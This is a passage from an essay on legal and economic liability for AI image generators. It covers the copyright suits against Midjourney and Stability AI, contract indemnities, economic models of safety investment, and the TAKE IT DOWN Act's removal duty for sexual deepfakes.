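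Opponents of liability reply that open models have many benefits that the developer is never paid for. Small firms can build on them without renting models from OpenAI or Google, and researchers can examine them directly. For example, Yang and colleagues had to run their own copy of the model in an Alibaba image editor to show that all of the editor's protection came from the software around the model. Opponents argue that a company that pays for all the harm and collects few of the benefits will publish too little.

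An invented example illustrates how much the rule matters. Suppose a new open model would be worth $50 million to the public, and its developer could collect $5 million of that. Abusers would use it to do $20 million of harm. Filtering the training data would cost $2 million and prevent 30% of that harm.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's gain | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
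| No liability | Releases the model unfiltered | $5m | $30m |
| Strict liability for all the harm | Keeps the model to itself | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, with filtering as due care | Filters, then releases | $3m | $34m |

Strict liability works poorly because the developer would owe $14 million even after filtering. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it filters, so it filters and the public keeps access to the model. The victims bear the remaining $14 million in harm.

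The result depends on the figures. If the unfiltered model did $80 million of harm, the filtered model would still do $56 million, and releasing it would leave society $8 million worse off. To prevent that loss, a court would have to ask whether publishing the files was reasonable, as well as whether the developer had filtered the model. That question is much harder for a jury because the benefits are spread over strangers who will not be in court.

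If similar unfiltered models are already available, however, the new one adds little harm, and filtering it prevents even less. If the filter prevented 5% of $20 million in harm, it would save $1 million and cost $2 million, so a court should not require it. This is Stability AI's best argument about its later versions, but it is weaker because Stability AI itself released the first unfiltered model. Liability would do the most good when a developer is about to publish something abusers can't yet get, such as the first open model that makes convincing video from one photograph.

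Some also fear that American liability would favour foreign developers. Wan, the most popular open model for sexual videos, is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A US court could reach Alibaba because it does business and has assets in the United States, but an anonymous group of volunteers would be harder to reach.

It is also uncertain whether Stability AI, the last identifiable party in the chain, could pay. It is already defending a large copyright suit by Getty Images, and several thousand awards of $150,000 would be more than most companies of its kind could afford.

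### How far up the chain liability should go

Hay and Spier left open which suppliers should have paid for the Oklahoma City bombing, and the chain of suppliers behind a sexual deepfake is at least as long. The chip maker, the cloud company that rented out the computers and the group that compiled the training pictures all come before the developer, and the people who adapt models come between the developer and the app.

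Shavell's condition, that a party should have money at stake and some control over the injurer, disposes of several of these. A chip maker can't tell a model that will draw armchairs from one that will undress teenagers, and charging it would raise the price of every computer. A cloud company renting machines to a developer knows little more. (One that hosts an undressing site after a complaint knows a good deal, and is really in the position of a host.)

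The group that compiled the training images had more control, since it could have checked its links against databases of known abuse images. But it was a non-profit with little money, and Stability AI chose what to train on and could have run the same check. Holding Stability AI liable gives it a reason to insist on clean data from its suppliers, which puts pressure on the compilers without a second lawsuit.

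Someone who trains a model to reproduce a real woman's body and uploads it has deliberately chosen a particular victim, and deserves liability more than anyone except the user. But he is often as hard to find as the app's operator. The site that hosts his file usually has at least an account for him and can delete the file, so it is the natural party to hold liable if it ignores a complaint or never checks what it hosts. Stability AI should be liable only if it released a model with an ability it knew how to leave out, at a time when leaving it out would have made a difference. The plaintiffs will have to show which version of the model was on the man's phone before anyone can tell whether Stability AI is liable on that basis.

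## Copyright suits against image generators, and who pays by contract

Copyright owners have been suing Stability AI and its competitors since 2023, and they have almost every legal and practical advantage that victims of sexual deepfakes lack. A film studio knows which characters it owns, can look for copies by typing their names into the generator, and can afford lawyers. American copyright law lets it recover up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work without proving what it lost. Section 230 does not protect a company against federal copyright claims. Many users are also firms with money, such as advertising agencies.

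### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Midjourney trains its own image models and sells access to them by subscription, so it is both developer and deployer. Disney and Universal sued it in Los Angeles in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) includes many pages of Midjourney's images of their characters, including Darth Vader, Shrek and Homer Simpson. Many of the prompts were very short, and one user typed only "yoda".

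Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September 2025 over Warner's own works, according to Mogin Law's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*. Judge John Kronstadt joined the two cases in November.

Earlier copyright suits against AI developers mostly concerned training. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out that Disney and Universal's suit against Midjourney concentrates on the generated images, which raises the question of who did the copying. The studios argue that Midjourney did. In case the court decides that the subscribers did, they also claim that Midjourney encouraged their infringement and profited from copying it could have stopped.

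Midjourney argues that copyright law's fair use exception allows it to train on the studios' characters (Sizov, 2026, *Midjourney*). It has also asked for information about the studios' own use of AI, hoping to show that training on unlicensed material is normal in their industry. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information (Atkins, 2026, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*).

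In September the same court approved an evidence plan that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Few individual victims could afford to search such a collection. By early December there seemed to be no public ruling on who made the allegedly infringing copies.

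The nearest ruling came in the same three studios' suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo generator. In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. At that stage he had to assume that the studios' allegations were true. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios alleged that Hailuo's pictures often contained costumes and background details that the prompt had not mentioned. That supports their claim that the company did the copying, because the user cannot have supplied those details. MiniMax had also advertised Hailuo with pictures of the studios' superheroes, and the judge found this enough to support a claim that it encouraged users to infringe.

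### The suits against Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023. During the trial in June 2025, it dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim over the images users generated, since Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. The judge ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy because it does not store the photographs. She gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

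Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim because some older versions of Stability AI's model put Getty watermarks on generated pictures. Stability AI argued that its users were responsible for the watermarks, but the judge disagreed because the company, not its users, controlled the training pictures.

In the United States, a group of artists led by Sarah Andersen claims that Stability AI, by distributing Stable Diffusion, induced other people to infringe copyright. A federal judge let that claim go ahead in 2024, in the ruling summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024). Others have sued over training alone, including a car photography company that says Stability AI and two other firms trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The developer is the obvious defendant in a training case because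 users take no part in training.

### When a toolmaker answers for its users

A direct infringer makes, distributes or displays a copy without permission, and is liable however careful it was. A secondary infringer is liable for a copy someone else made. American judges developed the rules for secondary liability in a series of cases about new technologies.

Disney and Universal also sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* notes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that selling a machine does not make the seller liable for its customers' infringement if the machine has substantial lawful uses. Sony won because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added that a company is liable if it promotes its product as a means of infringing, as two file-sharing services had done.

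Lower courts also held companies liable if they knew about infringement and materially helped it. The Supreme Court rejected that rule on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A monitoring company had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices of more than 160,000 apparent copyright infringements by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox suspended some accounts and kept serving others. A jury had awarded the record companies nearly $1 billion.

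The Court reversed this. It held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough (Crouch 2026, *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*). Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but did not join the majority's opinion.

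Cox did not change the rule on vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if the company had no knowledge or intent. The studios therefore have four possible claims over the pictures.

| Claim | What the studios must show | How strong it looks against Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney itself made or displayed the copies | Fairly strong, because its model draws the character and its public gallery displays the results |
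| Inducement | Midjourney encouraged users to infringe | Depends on whether the gallery counts as encouragement |
| Tailored service | The service has no substantial lawful use | Weak, because people draw many other things with it |
| Vicarious liability | Midjourney could stop the copying and profited directly from it | Strong on control, less certain on profit |

Midjourney asked for judgment on the inducement claim in July 2026, arguing that a provider is not liable merely because some users misuse its service (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios answer that the motion does not address vicarious liability and that their complaints are full of evidence of intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Their best evidence is the gallery, where anyone could search for "Iron Man"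 and see the results and the prompts that produced them. Midjourney says that none of this is the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

Cox has had mixed effects on other AI cases. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that news publishers suing OpenAI dropped their claim that it had materially contributed to users' infringement. But a court refused to dismiss a claim against Nvidia, whose toolkit for building AI models allegedly included scripts that fetched a collection containing pirated books. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the ruling was based on those scripts and not on the toolkit as a whole. Plaintiffs may therefore do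 better to challenge a specific feature of a general tool than the whole tool.

The vicarious claim depends on control and profit. In a case against eBay, a judge found that being able to remove a listing did not prove that eBay could stop the sellers' infringement, according to *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* on Eric Goldman's blog. Midjourney has much more control, because it sees each prompt, makes the picture itself and already refuses requests for nudity and violence. Profit is harder to prove. An appeals court threw out the vicarious verdict against Cox because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. The studios argue that their characters draw people to Midjourney, and that it charges more for plans that allow more pictures.

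The test for vicarious liability is nearly the same as Shavell's condition for holding one party liable for another's wrongs, which is that the party has control over the wrongdoer and assets at stake. Inducement depends on the company's state of mind, which is a poor guide to the cost of prevention. The result in Cox is still easy to defend, because an internet provider's main remedy is to cut off a whole household, including people who have done nothing wrong. An image generator, by contrast, can refuse one picture and still let the user make others. If a court applied only the contributory rule to both, a company that could stop most infringement on its image generator for a fraction of a cent per picture would owe nothing so long as it kept characters such as Batman out of its advertising.

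### Who can prevent the copying most cheaply

Someone who types "Darth Vader" knows he is asking for somebody else's character. He can avoid infringement by asking for a different villain, and it seems fair to hold him liable if he sells T-shirts printed with the result. But a user who asks for "a cartoon sponge in shorts" may get SpongeBob SquarePants without having thought of him. He might also fail to recognise a less famous character, so only the developer can prevent this kind of accidental infringement.

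A studio knows best what it owns and whom it has licensed, and with a few hours' work it can give the developer a list of names and sample pictures. Disney and Universal sent Midjourney letters naming characters they had found in its output. According to their complaint, Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, but it never answered Universal. The studios propose that Midjourney refuse prompts that ask for their characters and check finished pictures for them, as they say other generators do.

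As an invented example, suppose users make 100,000 pictures of a studio's characters each month, and each picture costs the studio 50 cents in lost licence fees, for a total of $50,000. A check would stop 80% of these pictures and cost the developer $10,000, including the loss from annoyed subscribers. The studio could compile a list of its characters for $2,000, while the developer would spend $45,000 to find out for itself who owns which character.

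With the studio's list of characters, preventing $40,000 of loss costs $12,000. Without the list, it costs $55,000, which is more than the loss itself. The cheapest arrangement is for the studio to supply the list and the developer to act on it. A legal rule could encourage this by making the developer liable only for characters on a list it had received.

Such a rule would need limits. A studio loses nothing when a filter wrongly blocks a parody, a newspaper cartoon or an unrelated character in a black helmet, so it has a reason to make its list too long. A name filter also misses users who describe a character without naming him. After Cox, receiving a list does not by itself create contributory liability, so the developer's reason to act on it has to come from direct or vicarious liability, or from a contract.

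### Bargaining around the law

A studio and a developer can bargain, so the Coase theorem comes much closer to applying to their copyright disputes than to sexual deepfakes. Where the theorem applies, the legal rule determines only who pays whom.

If the law in the example makes the developer pay nothing, the studio loses $50,000 a month. The list and the check would reduce that loss by $40,000. The list costs the studio $2,000 to make and the check costs the developer $10,000 to run, so the studio would make the list and pay the developer more than $10,000 to run the check. The two would share a gain of $28,000. If the developer must instead pay for every copy, the list and the check reduce its damages by $40,000. After paying $10,000 for the check, it can offer the studio up to $30,000 for the list. The gain to share is again $28,000, and the developer runs the check in both cases.

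If users would pay $1 for each picture, blocking would be a mistake, because the studio could license the characters for 60 cents a picture and everybody would be better off. The studios already license their characters to other companies, so this outcome is realistic. According to Sizov, the studios' lead lawyer said that they want to stop Midjourney copying their films and shows, not close its business.

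Bargaining is difficult even here. There are millions of copyright owners, and a photographer with a few hundred pictures cannot negotiate with every generator company. The parties also disagree about the law, which makes it hard to agree on a price. After a clear ruling on direct infringement, they would probably settle quickly.

The victim of a sexual deepfake cannot bargain, because she would have to pay every app in advance not to make nude images of her, and the apps could profit by threatening to make them of anyone.

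The companies in the chain can still bargain with each other, but they will bargain to reduce what they owe, not the victim's harm. If the developer or the deployer is liable, it can pay the other to run a filter, but if neither is liable, their contract won't include one. So whether the law makes a solvent firm liable matters more than which one it chooses, provided that each firm can check that the other keeps the agreement.

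### The indemnities that developers offer business customers

The indemnity in xAI's terms makes users cover the company's losses. By contrast, in 2023 Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each began offering some business customers indemnities against copyright claims over the output of their AI tools.

A customer can badly need contractual protection against copyright claims. Suppose an advertising agency asks for a picture of a sailor and publishes one that happens to copy an illustrator's work. The agency is a direct infringer even though it acted innocently, and in the United States it can owe up to $30,000 for the work. The developer is the better party to bear this risk because it can inspect the training data and the agency cannot.

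The four promises, as the companies first set them out, have much in common:

- Adobe covered pictures from certain features of its Firefly generator, for customers on qualifying business plans. It trained Firefly mainly on licensed stock pictures and on older works no longer in copyright, which makes claims less likely.
- Microsoft required customers to keep its built-in filters switched on. Companies building their own apps on its service also had to add further safeguards and test them.
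- Google covered claims about its training data as well as claims about output, but not output that the customer had deliberately used to infringe.
- OpenAI covered business customers and developers who paid for its service, but not people using the free version of ChatGPT. It excluded customers who knew or should have known that the output was infringing, or had switched off its filters.

Customers usually also lose protection if they upload material they have no right to use. The promises therefore divide the risk much as Calabresi would. The developer pays for claims over what it alone controls, chiefly the training data, and the customer pays for claims over its own choices. An agency that asks for Darth Vader by name should expect to pay for any resulting claim itself.

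Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at a year's fees, and a cap that applies to the indemnity can remove most of its value. Under such a cap, an agency that pays $6,000 a year and owes an illustrator $30,000 must still pay $24,000 itself. Customers should look for a clause that exempts the indemnity from the cap, which large buyers can often negotiate.

Midjourney's terms long did the reverse, warning that the company would collect from users who knowingly infringed any money they had cost it. That is reasonable when the user is selling fake Disney T-shirts, but it doesn't help the agency in the sailor example.

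None of these indemnities requires a developer to pay a person whose face a user has put into a sexual image. They cover claims against paying customers who have behaved properly, which excludes users who make sexual deepfakes.

### Two models of who invests in safety

Contracts between a developer and its business clients also affect how much each spends on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. In its example, the firms are travel agencies. If their chatbots give customers bad legal advice, the agencies lose money through fines or damage to their reputations.

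The provider first decides how much safety training to do, measured by the data it collects, n. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm adds its own safety data, k, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are, and β how quickly more data prevents them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data.

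Tsoy shows that each firm aims for a fixed total level of safety and buys only as much data as it needs to reach it, so firms buy less data when the provider does more training. The provider's training is valuable because it saves all the firms money at once. But the provider pays the full cost and recovers only part of the gain through its fees, so it may train too little.

Invented figures in Tsoy's formulas illustrate the problem. Suppose there are ten firms, data costs the same for everyone, ρ is ½, each firm's target is 8 units, and the provider captures half the gain through a subscription fee. The provider collects 6.25 units of data, counting the one unit its model starts with. Those units contribute their square root, 2.5, toward each firm's target, so each firm buys another 5.5. The industry would spend 6.25 units less overall if the provider collected 25 units and each firm bought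 3. Safety is the same in both cases, but in the first, ten firms separately do work that the provider could do for all of them. With other figures, the provider's shortfall also lowers safety.

Competition has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so firms together spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety and profits stay the same because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees, as Coase's argument predicts. Adding new liability does change safety. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages investment. The first effect is stronger when training can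 prevent most of the accidents.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one firm that adapts the provider's product. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the firm alone, the final product can be less safe than with no rule. The provider can do less safety work because the firm must still meet the standard, and the firm may then do no more than the standard requires. Stronger standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

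In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, though a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler cost function and to their not modelling competition among client firms. The disagreement matters to a regulator deciding whether to set rules only for apps. Covering the developer as well avoids the risk that Laufer and colleagues identify, and in Tsoy's model a moderate standard for the developer does not reduce safety.

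Both models concern general AI services, not image abuse. Tsoy covers only everyday errors that more training data makes rarer, not an abuser who rewords his prompt after each refusal. Tsoy also assumes that firms care about accidents because they lose money on them. When the victim is a stranger who cannot sue or take her business elsewhere, b may be close to zero, and at zero neither the provider nor its clients pay for any safety training.

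## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: hosts must remove images on notice

Since 1998, American law has also let copyright owners act against a copy without suing, by sending a notice to the site where it appears. A site that ignores valid notices can lose its immunity from damages. Victims of sexual deepfakes had no similar federal right until the U.S. Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Besides penalizing users, the Act requires hosts to remove intimate images published without consent, whether real or fake, when the person shown asks. Hosts had a year to prepare before this duty took effect on May 19, 2026.

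### From notice to removal

The person in the picture can give notice, or she can authorise somebody else to do it for her. The notice must be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the host to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent, with any facts that would help the host to judge
- contact details

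She does not have to name the person who posted the image or go to court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, says she doesn't need an account with the host either.

The host must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. Within the same time, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". It must also explain the removal process in plain language where people will see it.

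A host that fails to comply reasonably can owe up to $53,088 per violation, and Congress extended the FTC's usual powers to cover non-profit hosts. The victim receives none of that money, and the Act gives her no right to sue a host that ignores her.

The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for their users' content, which in the FTC's view includes messaging and gaming services. It also applies to any public site that regularly publishes or hosts intimate images without consent. It does not apply to internet access providers, e-mail, or sites that mostly offer material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments page.

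*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) reports that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, has criticised this last exclusion. The exclusion leaves only a small gap, because it does not protect a site that makes a business of such images.

A larger gap is that the Act covers only images that show, roughly, nudity or sexual activity. Pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie don't qualify, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*. The Act probably would not have helped the South Carolina woman whose photograph Grok turned into a bikini picture.

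### Why the host is well placed to stop the spread

Once a picture is on a social network, only the host can remove every copy there. The user who posted it can delete only that post, and a separate developer or deployer has no access to any copy. The host can rarely tell from the picture alone whether the person shown consented, but a notice supplies that information, much as a studio's list identifies the characters a generator may not draw.

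Hashing lets a host find the copies with little computation and storage. A program reduces each picture to a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with those of removed pictures. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash changes only slightly when somebody shrinks or recompresses the picture. Meta's free PDQ program, for example, produces a 256-bit hash and, at its usual setting, treats two pictures as the same if no more than 31 bits differ. A million such hashes take up 32 megabytes, about as much as a short video.

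The Act doesn't define "identical". A host that matched only exact files could argue that it had complied, though a user could evade the match by cropping the picture slightly. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that such ambiguities let companies do the minimum. The FTC suggests that hosts use hashing to stop removed pictures from being reposted, and that they share the hashes through StopNCII.org, or through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the victim is a minor. Sharing would save victims from having to find and notify each host, but the FTC does not require it.

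Hashing doesn't catch a new picture of the same woman. Pfefferkorn notes that a generator can produce variations quickly, while the victim has to report each one.

### Harm before the notice

How much removal achieves depends on how quickly people view the picture. Suppose one picture spreads as a joke and its daily views halve every day, while another appears in searches for the victim's name and its daily views halve every 90 days. The table gives the share of each picture's total views that removal prevents.

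| Picture | Victim finds it after | Host removes it at once | Host removes it after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads as a joke | 1 day | 50% | 13% |
| Spreads as a joke | 30 days | 0% | 0% |
| Turns up in searches | 1 day | 99% | 98% |
| Turns up in searches | 30 days | 79% | 78% |

The Act is much better suited to images that turn up in searches than to images shared as a joke. Victims particularly fear searchable images, according to Pfefferkorn, because an employer or a new partner may find them years later. When an image is shared as a joke, 48 hours is a long time to wait for removal, and a victim who learns of it after a month gains almost nothing from having it taken down.

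Many victims never see the picture. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that much of this material circulates in private groups and disappearing messages. The Act also excludes e-mail services, which a co-worker might use to send a picture round the office. Hosts cannot delete copies that people have saved to their phones.

### Removing too much or too little

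A host risks a penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up but almost nothing for wrongly removing one. The Act bars claims against a host for removing, in good faith, a picture that appeared to have been published unlawfully. It gives the person who posted a removed picture no right of appeal and sets no penalty for false notices.

Pfefferkorn told Indicator that hosts will remove whatever people report. She is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. President Trump has told Congress that he intends to use the law himself.

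Her prediction depends on how likely the penalty is. Let v be the chance that a notice is genuine, e the chance that the host pays the penalty F for ignoring a genuine one, and r what the host loses by deleting a lawful picture. The host does better to delete if

v × e × F > (1 − v) × r

With invented values of 1% for e and $1 for r, the left side is $531 × v, and the host deletes whenever v is above 0.2%. It would remove a picture even if it were 99% sure the notice was false. Suppose that leaving a genuine victim's picture up does a further $1,000 of harm and deleting a lawful one costs its owner $100. Removal would then reduce expected harm only when v is above 9%, so the host wrongly removes pictures for which v is between 0.2% and 9%.

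But if e is only one in 10,000, the host deletes only when v is above 16%, which is too rarely. The Act can therefore lead hosts to make either mistake, depending on how actively the FTC enforces it. Pfefferkorn expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X. Some hosts may then remove too much while others remove too little.

Neither kind of host has much reason to check whether a notice is true. If half the notices were false, a $5 review would save lawful posters $50 on average but save the host at most $1. Copyright law addresses this by letting the uploader object and making people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. A better rule for intimate images would keep the picture hidden during a review and restore it if the notice proved false. A few more days online may harm a victim greatly, while most lawful posters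 would lose little if their picture were hidden for that long.

### The record since May 2026

The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about hosts on the day the duty began. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 undressing sites. It did not name the sites publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) urged victims to report any host that missed the deadline. By early December the agency seemed not to have sued anyone or collected a penalty under the removal duty.

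Prosecutors have made more use of the Act's criminal part. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published sexual deepfakes of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

No one seems to have challenged the removal duty in court either. Pfefferkorn doubts that the duty to look for copies is constitutional, noting that federal law deliberately does not require hosts to search for child abuse images. But the big hosts have little reason to sue. Meta, for example, supported the Act and told Indicator it had been complying for months before the deadline.

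The Act doesn't require companies to publish how many notices they receive or how quickly they act, so nobody outside the companies knows. In May, Pfefferkorn asked them to include these figures in their regular transparency reports by the end of 2026, along with the share of notices they reject and the number of pictures they restore. As of early December, none seems to have done so.

Independent tests mostly cover the reporting forms. Indicator checked 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on every one except Apple's App Store. Several of these reporting options were hard to find, and Bluesky did not appear to let people report without an account.

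Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, and describe it as burdensome and opaque. Most of the platforms kept a reported picture visible instead of removing it as a precaution, and some hid it only from the person who reported it. This suggests that hosts were not already removing everything on request. But Harlan and colleagues published in June, too soon to tell whether the penalty had changed what hosts do.

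The best evidence that legal pressure matters is an experiment on X from before the duty began, described in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026). Researchers, including a University of Michigan team, posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures and reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. Both groups contained the same kind of picture, so the difference probably lay in what X stood to lose. If the FTC uses the new penalty, X will have something to lose in nudity cases too.

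Some hosts may not respond to the Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, a period in which Congress passed the Act and the Mr. Deepfakes forum closed after a service provider cut it off. They used the forums' other pornography to estimate how many deepfakes people would have posted without these events. Activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, and they found no sign of removals.

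This evidence concerns the effect of the law's announcement, because the data end nearly eight months before hosts had to remove anything. Better generators may also explain part of the rise, because they would increase deepfakes but not other pornography. On one forum, the increase began before Congress voted. Still, a forum that exists to share such pictures is unlikely to comply willingly with a notice, and the FTC may struggle to find its owner.

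### Whether the duty gives anyone a reason to prevent the image

When the host is a separate company, the duty costs the developer and the deployer nothing. The deployer has been paid for the picture before the host deletes it, and the host doesn't have to tell either firm that a victim complained. Removal may make a picture less attractive to a user who wants an audience. But if half of the picture's $50 value in the earlier example came from other people seeing it, and removal halved the audience, the picture would still be worth $37.50 to the user, more than the $20 he expects to pay in damages. The Act also doesn't require the host to tell the victim who posted the picture, so it does little to raise the user's chance of being caught.

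X has more at stake because the company that must remove the picture may also have made it. Suppose that all 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Grok posted in nine days had been explicit enough for the Act, that women had reported 1% of them, and that each notice had cost $5 to handle. A filter that prevented the pictures would have saved the company $90,000 in handling notices. At the earlier rough estimates of 11 to 40 cents for each picture refused, the filter would have cost between $198,000 and $720,000. Even at the lower estimate, it would have paid for itself only if women had reported more than 2.2% of the pictures. If the company instead owed $10,000 for each picture of somebody who had not agreed, and one picture in ten showed such a person, it would owe $1.8 billion.

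The FTC's warning letters to undressing sites come closest to extending the duty to the makers of images. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) treats such a site as a covered platform and objects that it has no process for removal requests. Penalties for eight violations would exceed the roughly $420,000 that an average site may earn in a year. But a site could add a request form to meet this objection and keep undressing people. If it shows each picture only to the customer who ordered it, the victim may never have anything to report.

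Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires hosts to act before they receive a notice. They must assess the risk of illegal material appearing on their services, take steps to reduce that risk, and reassess it before making a significant change. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Ofcom has sent formal demands for information to two of the three forums they studied. According to Harlan and colleagues, an amendment to another British bill will add a 48-hour limit like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

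A company in X's position would then have to consider the risk of sexual deepfakes before it put an editing button under every photograph, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires it to act only after a victim finds the image and requests its removal.

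## Fake political images and scam adverts: losses spread over many people

The TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on victims to recognise themselves in a picture and complain, but some damaging fakes show no people. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a photograph that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half to inspect it. The bridge was intact, but 32 passenger and freight services were delayed.

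Nobody seems to have published the cost. As a guess, suppose 25 of the trains carried 100 passengers each, who all arrived half an hour late and valued their time at £10 an hour. Together they would have lost £12,500, but only £5 each, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. There was also nobody obvious to sue. Two weeks later the image's origin was still unverified and no formal investigation had begun, according to CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

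The person who made the picture could have prevented all of this at no expense. The generator's provider, if there was one, was much less able to prevent it, because film-makers and engineering teachers also have ordinary reasons to want pictures of damaged bridges, and a prompt may not reveal what the picture is for. Network Rail could hardly have ignored the photograph, because a train on a broken bridge would do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

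### Pictures of Maduro and the problem of standing

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Fake pictures of him in custody circulated before the government released a real one. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, found seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos of the operation that drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days, according to an AFP report carried by CEDMO. Not everything that circulated was made with AI, and one picture of a soldier with a hooded prisoner showed Saddam Hussein in 2003.

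This time people knew where some of the fakes came from. Tuquero (2026) reported in *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* that an X user said he had used AI to make a picture of soldiers escorting Maduro. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes using a watermark detector to confirm that others were made with Google's tools. X could have run a similar check on each upload if it had access to the detector.

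Even with a known maker, there was no likely plaintiff. American federal courts hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury of their own, a requirement called standing. A viewer briefly fooled by a false picture has lost something, but so have millions of others, and nobody can measure the loss in money. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues point out that the woman in a sexual deepfake clearly has standing, whereas a political deepfake harms society more than the politician it shows.

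The politician can sue for defamation, but must prove that the maker knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The judgment will probably come after the election, and the award will cover the damage to the politician's reputation but not the voters' losses.

The 2026 midterm campaign showed that standing can be an obstacle even when the defendants have money. Campaigns and their supporters had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated adverts by October 11, according to Wesleyan Media Project research reported in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). That is about $620,000 per advert, so the sponsors were neither poor nor hard to find. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) notes that no federal rule governs such adverts and that nobody yet knows their effect on voters. *AI is making it harder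 to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes experts' worry that voters will also start to doubt real pictures. That harm would be spread so thinly that few or none of the people who bear it would sue.

### Scam adverts with a famous face

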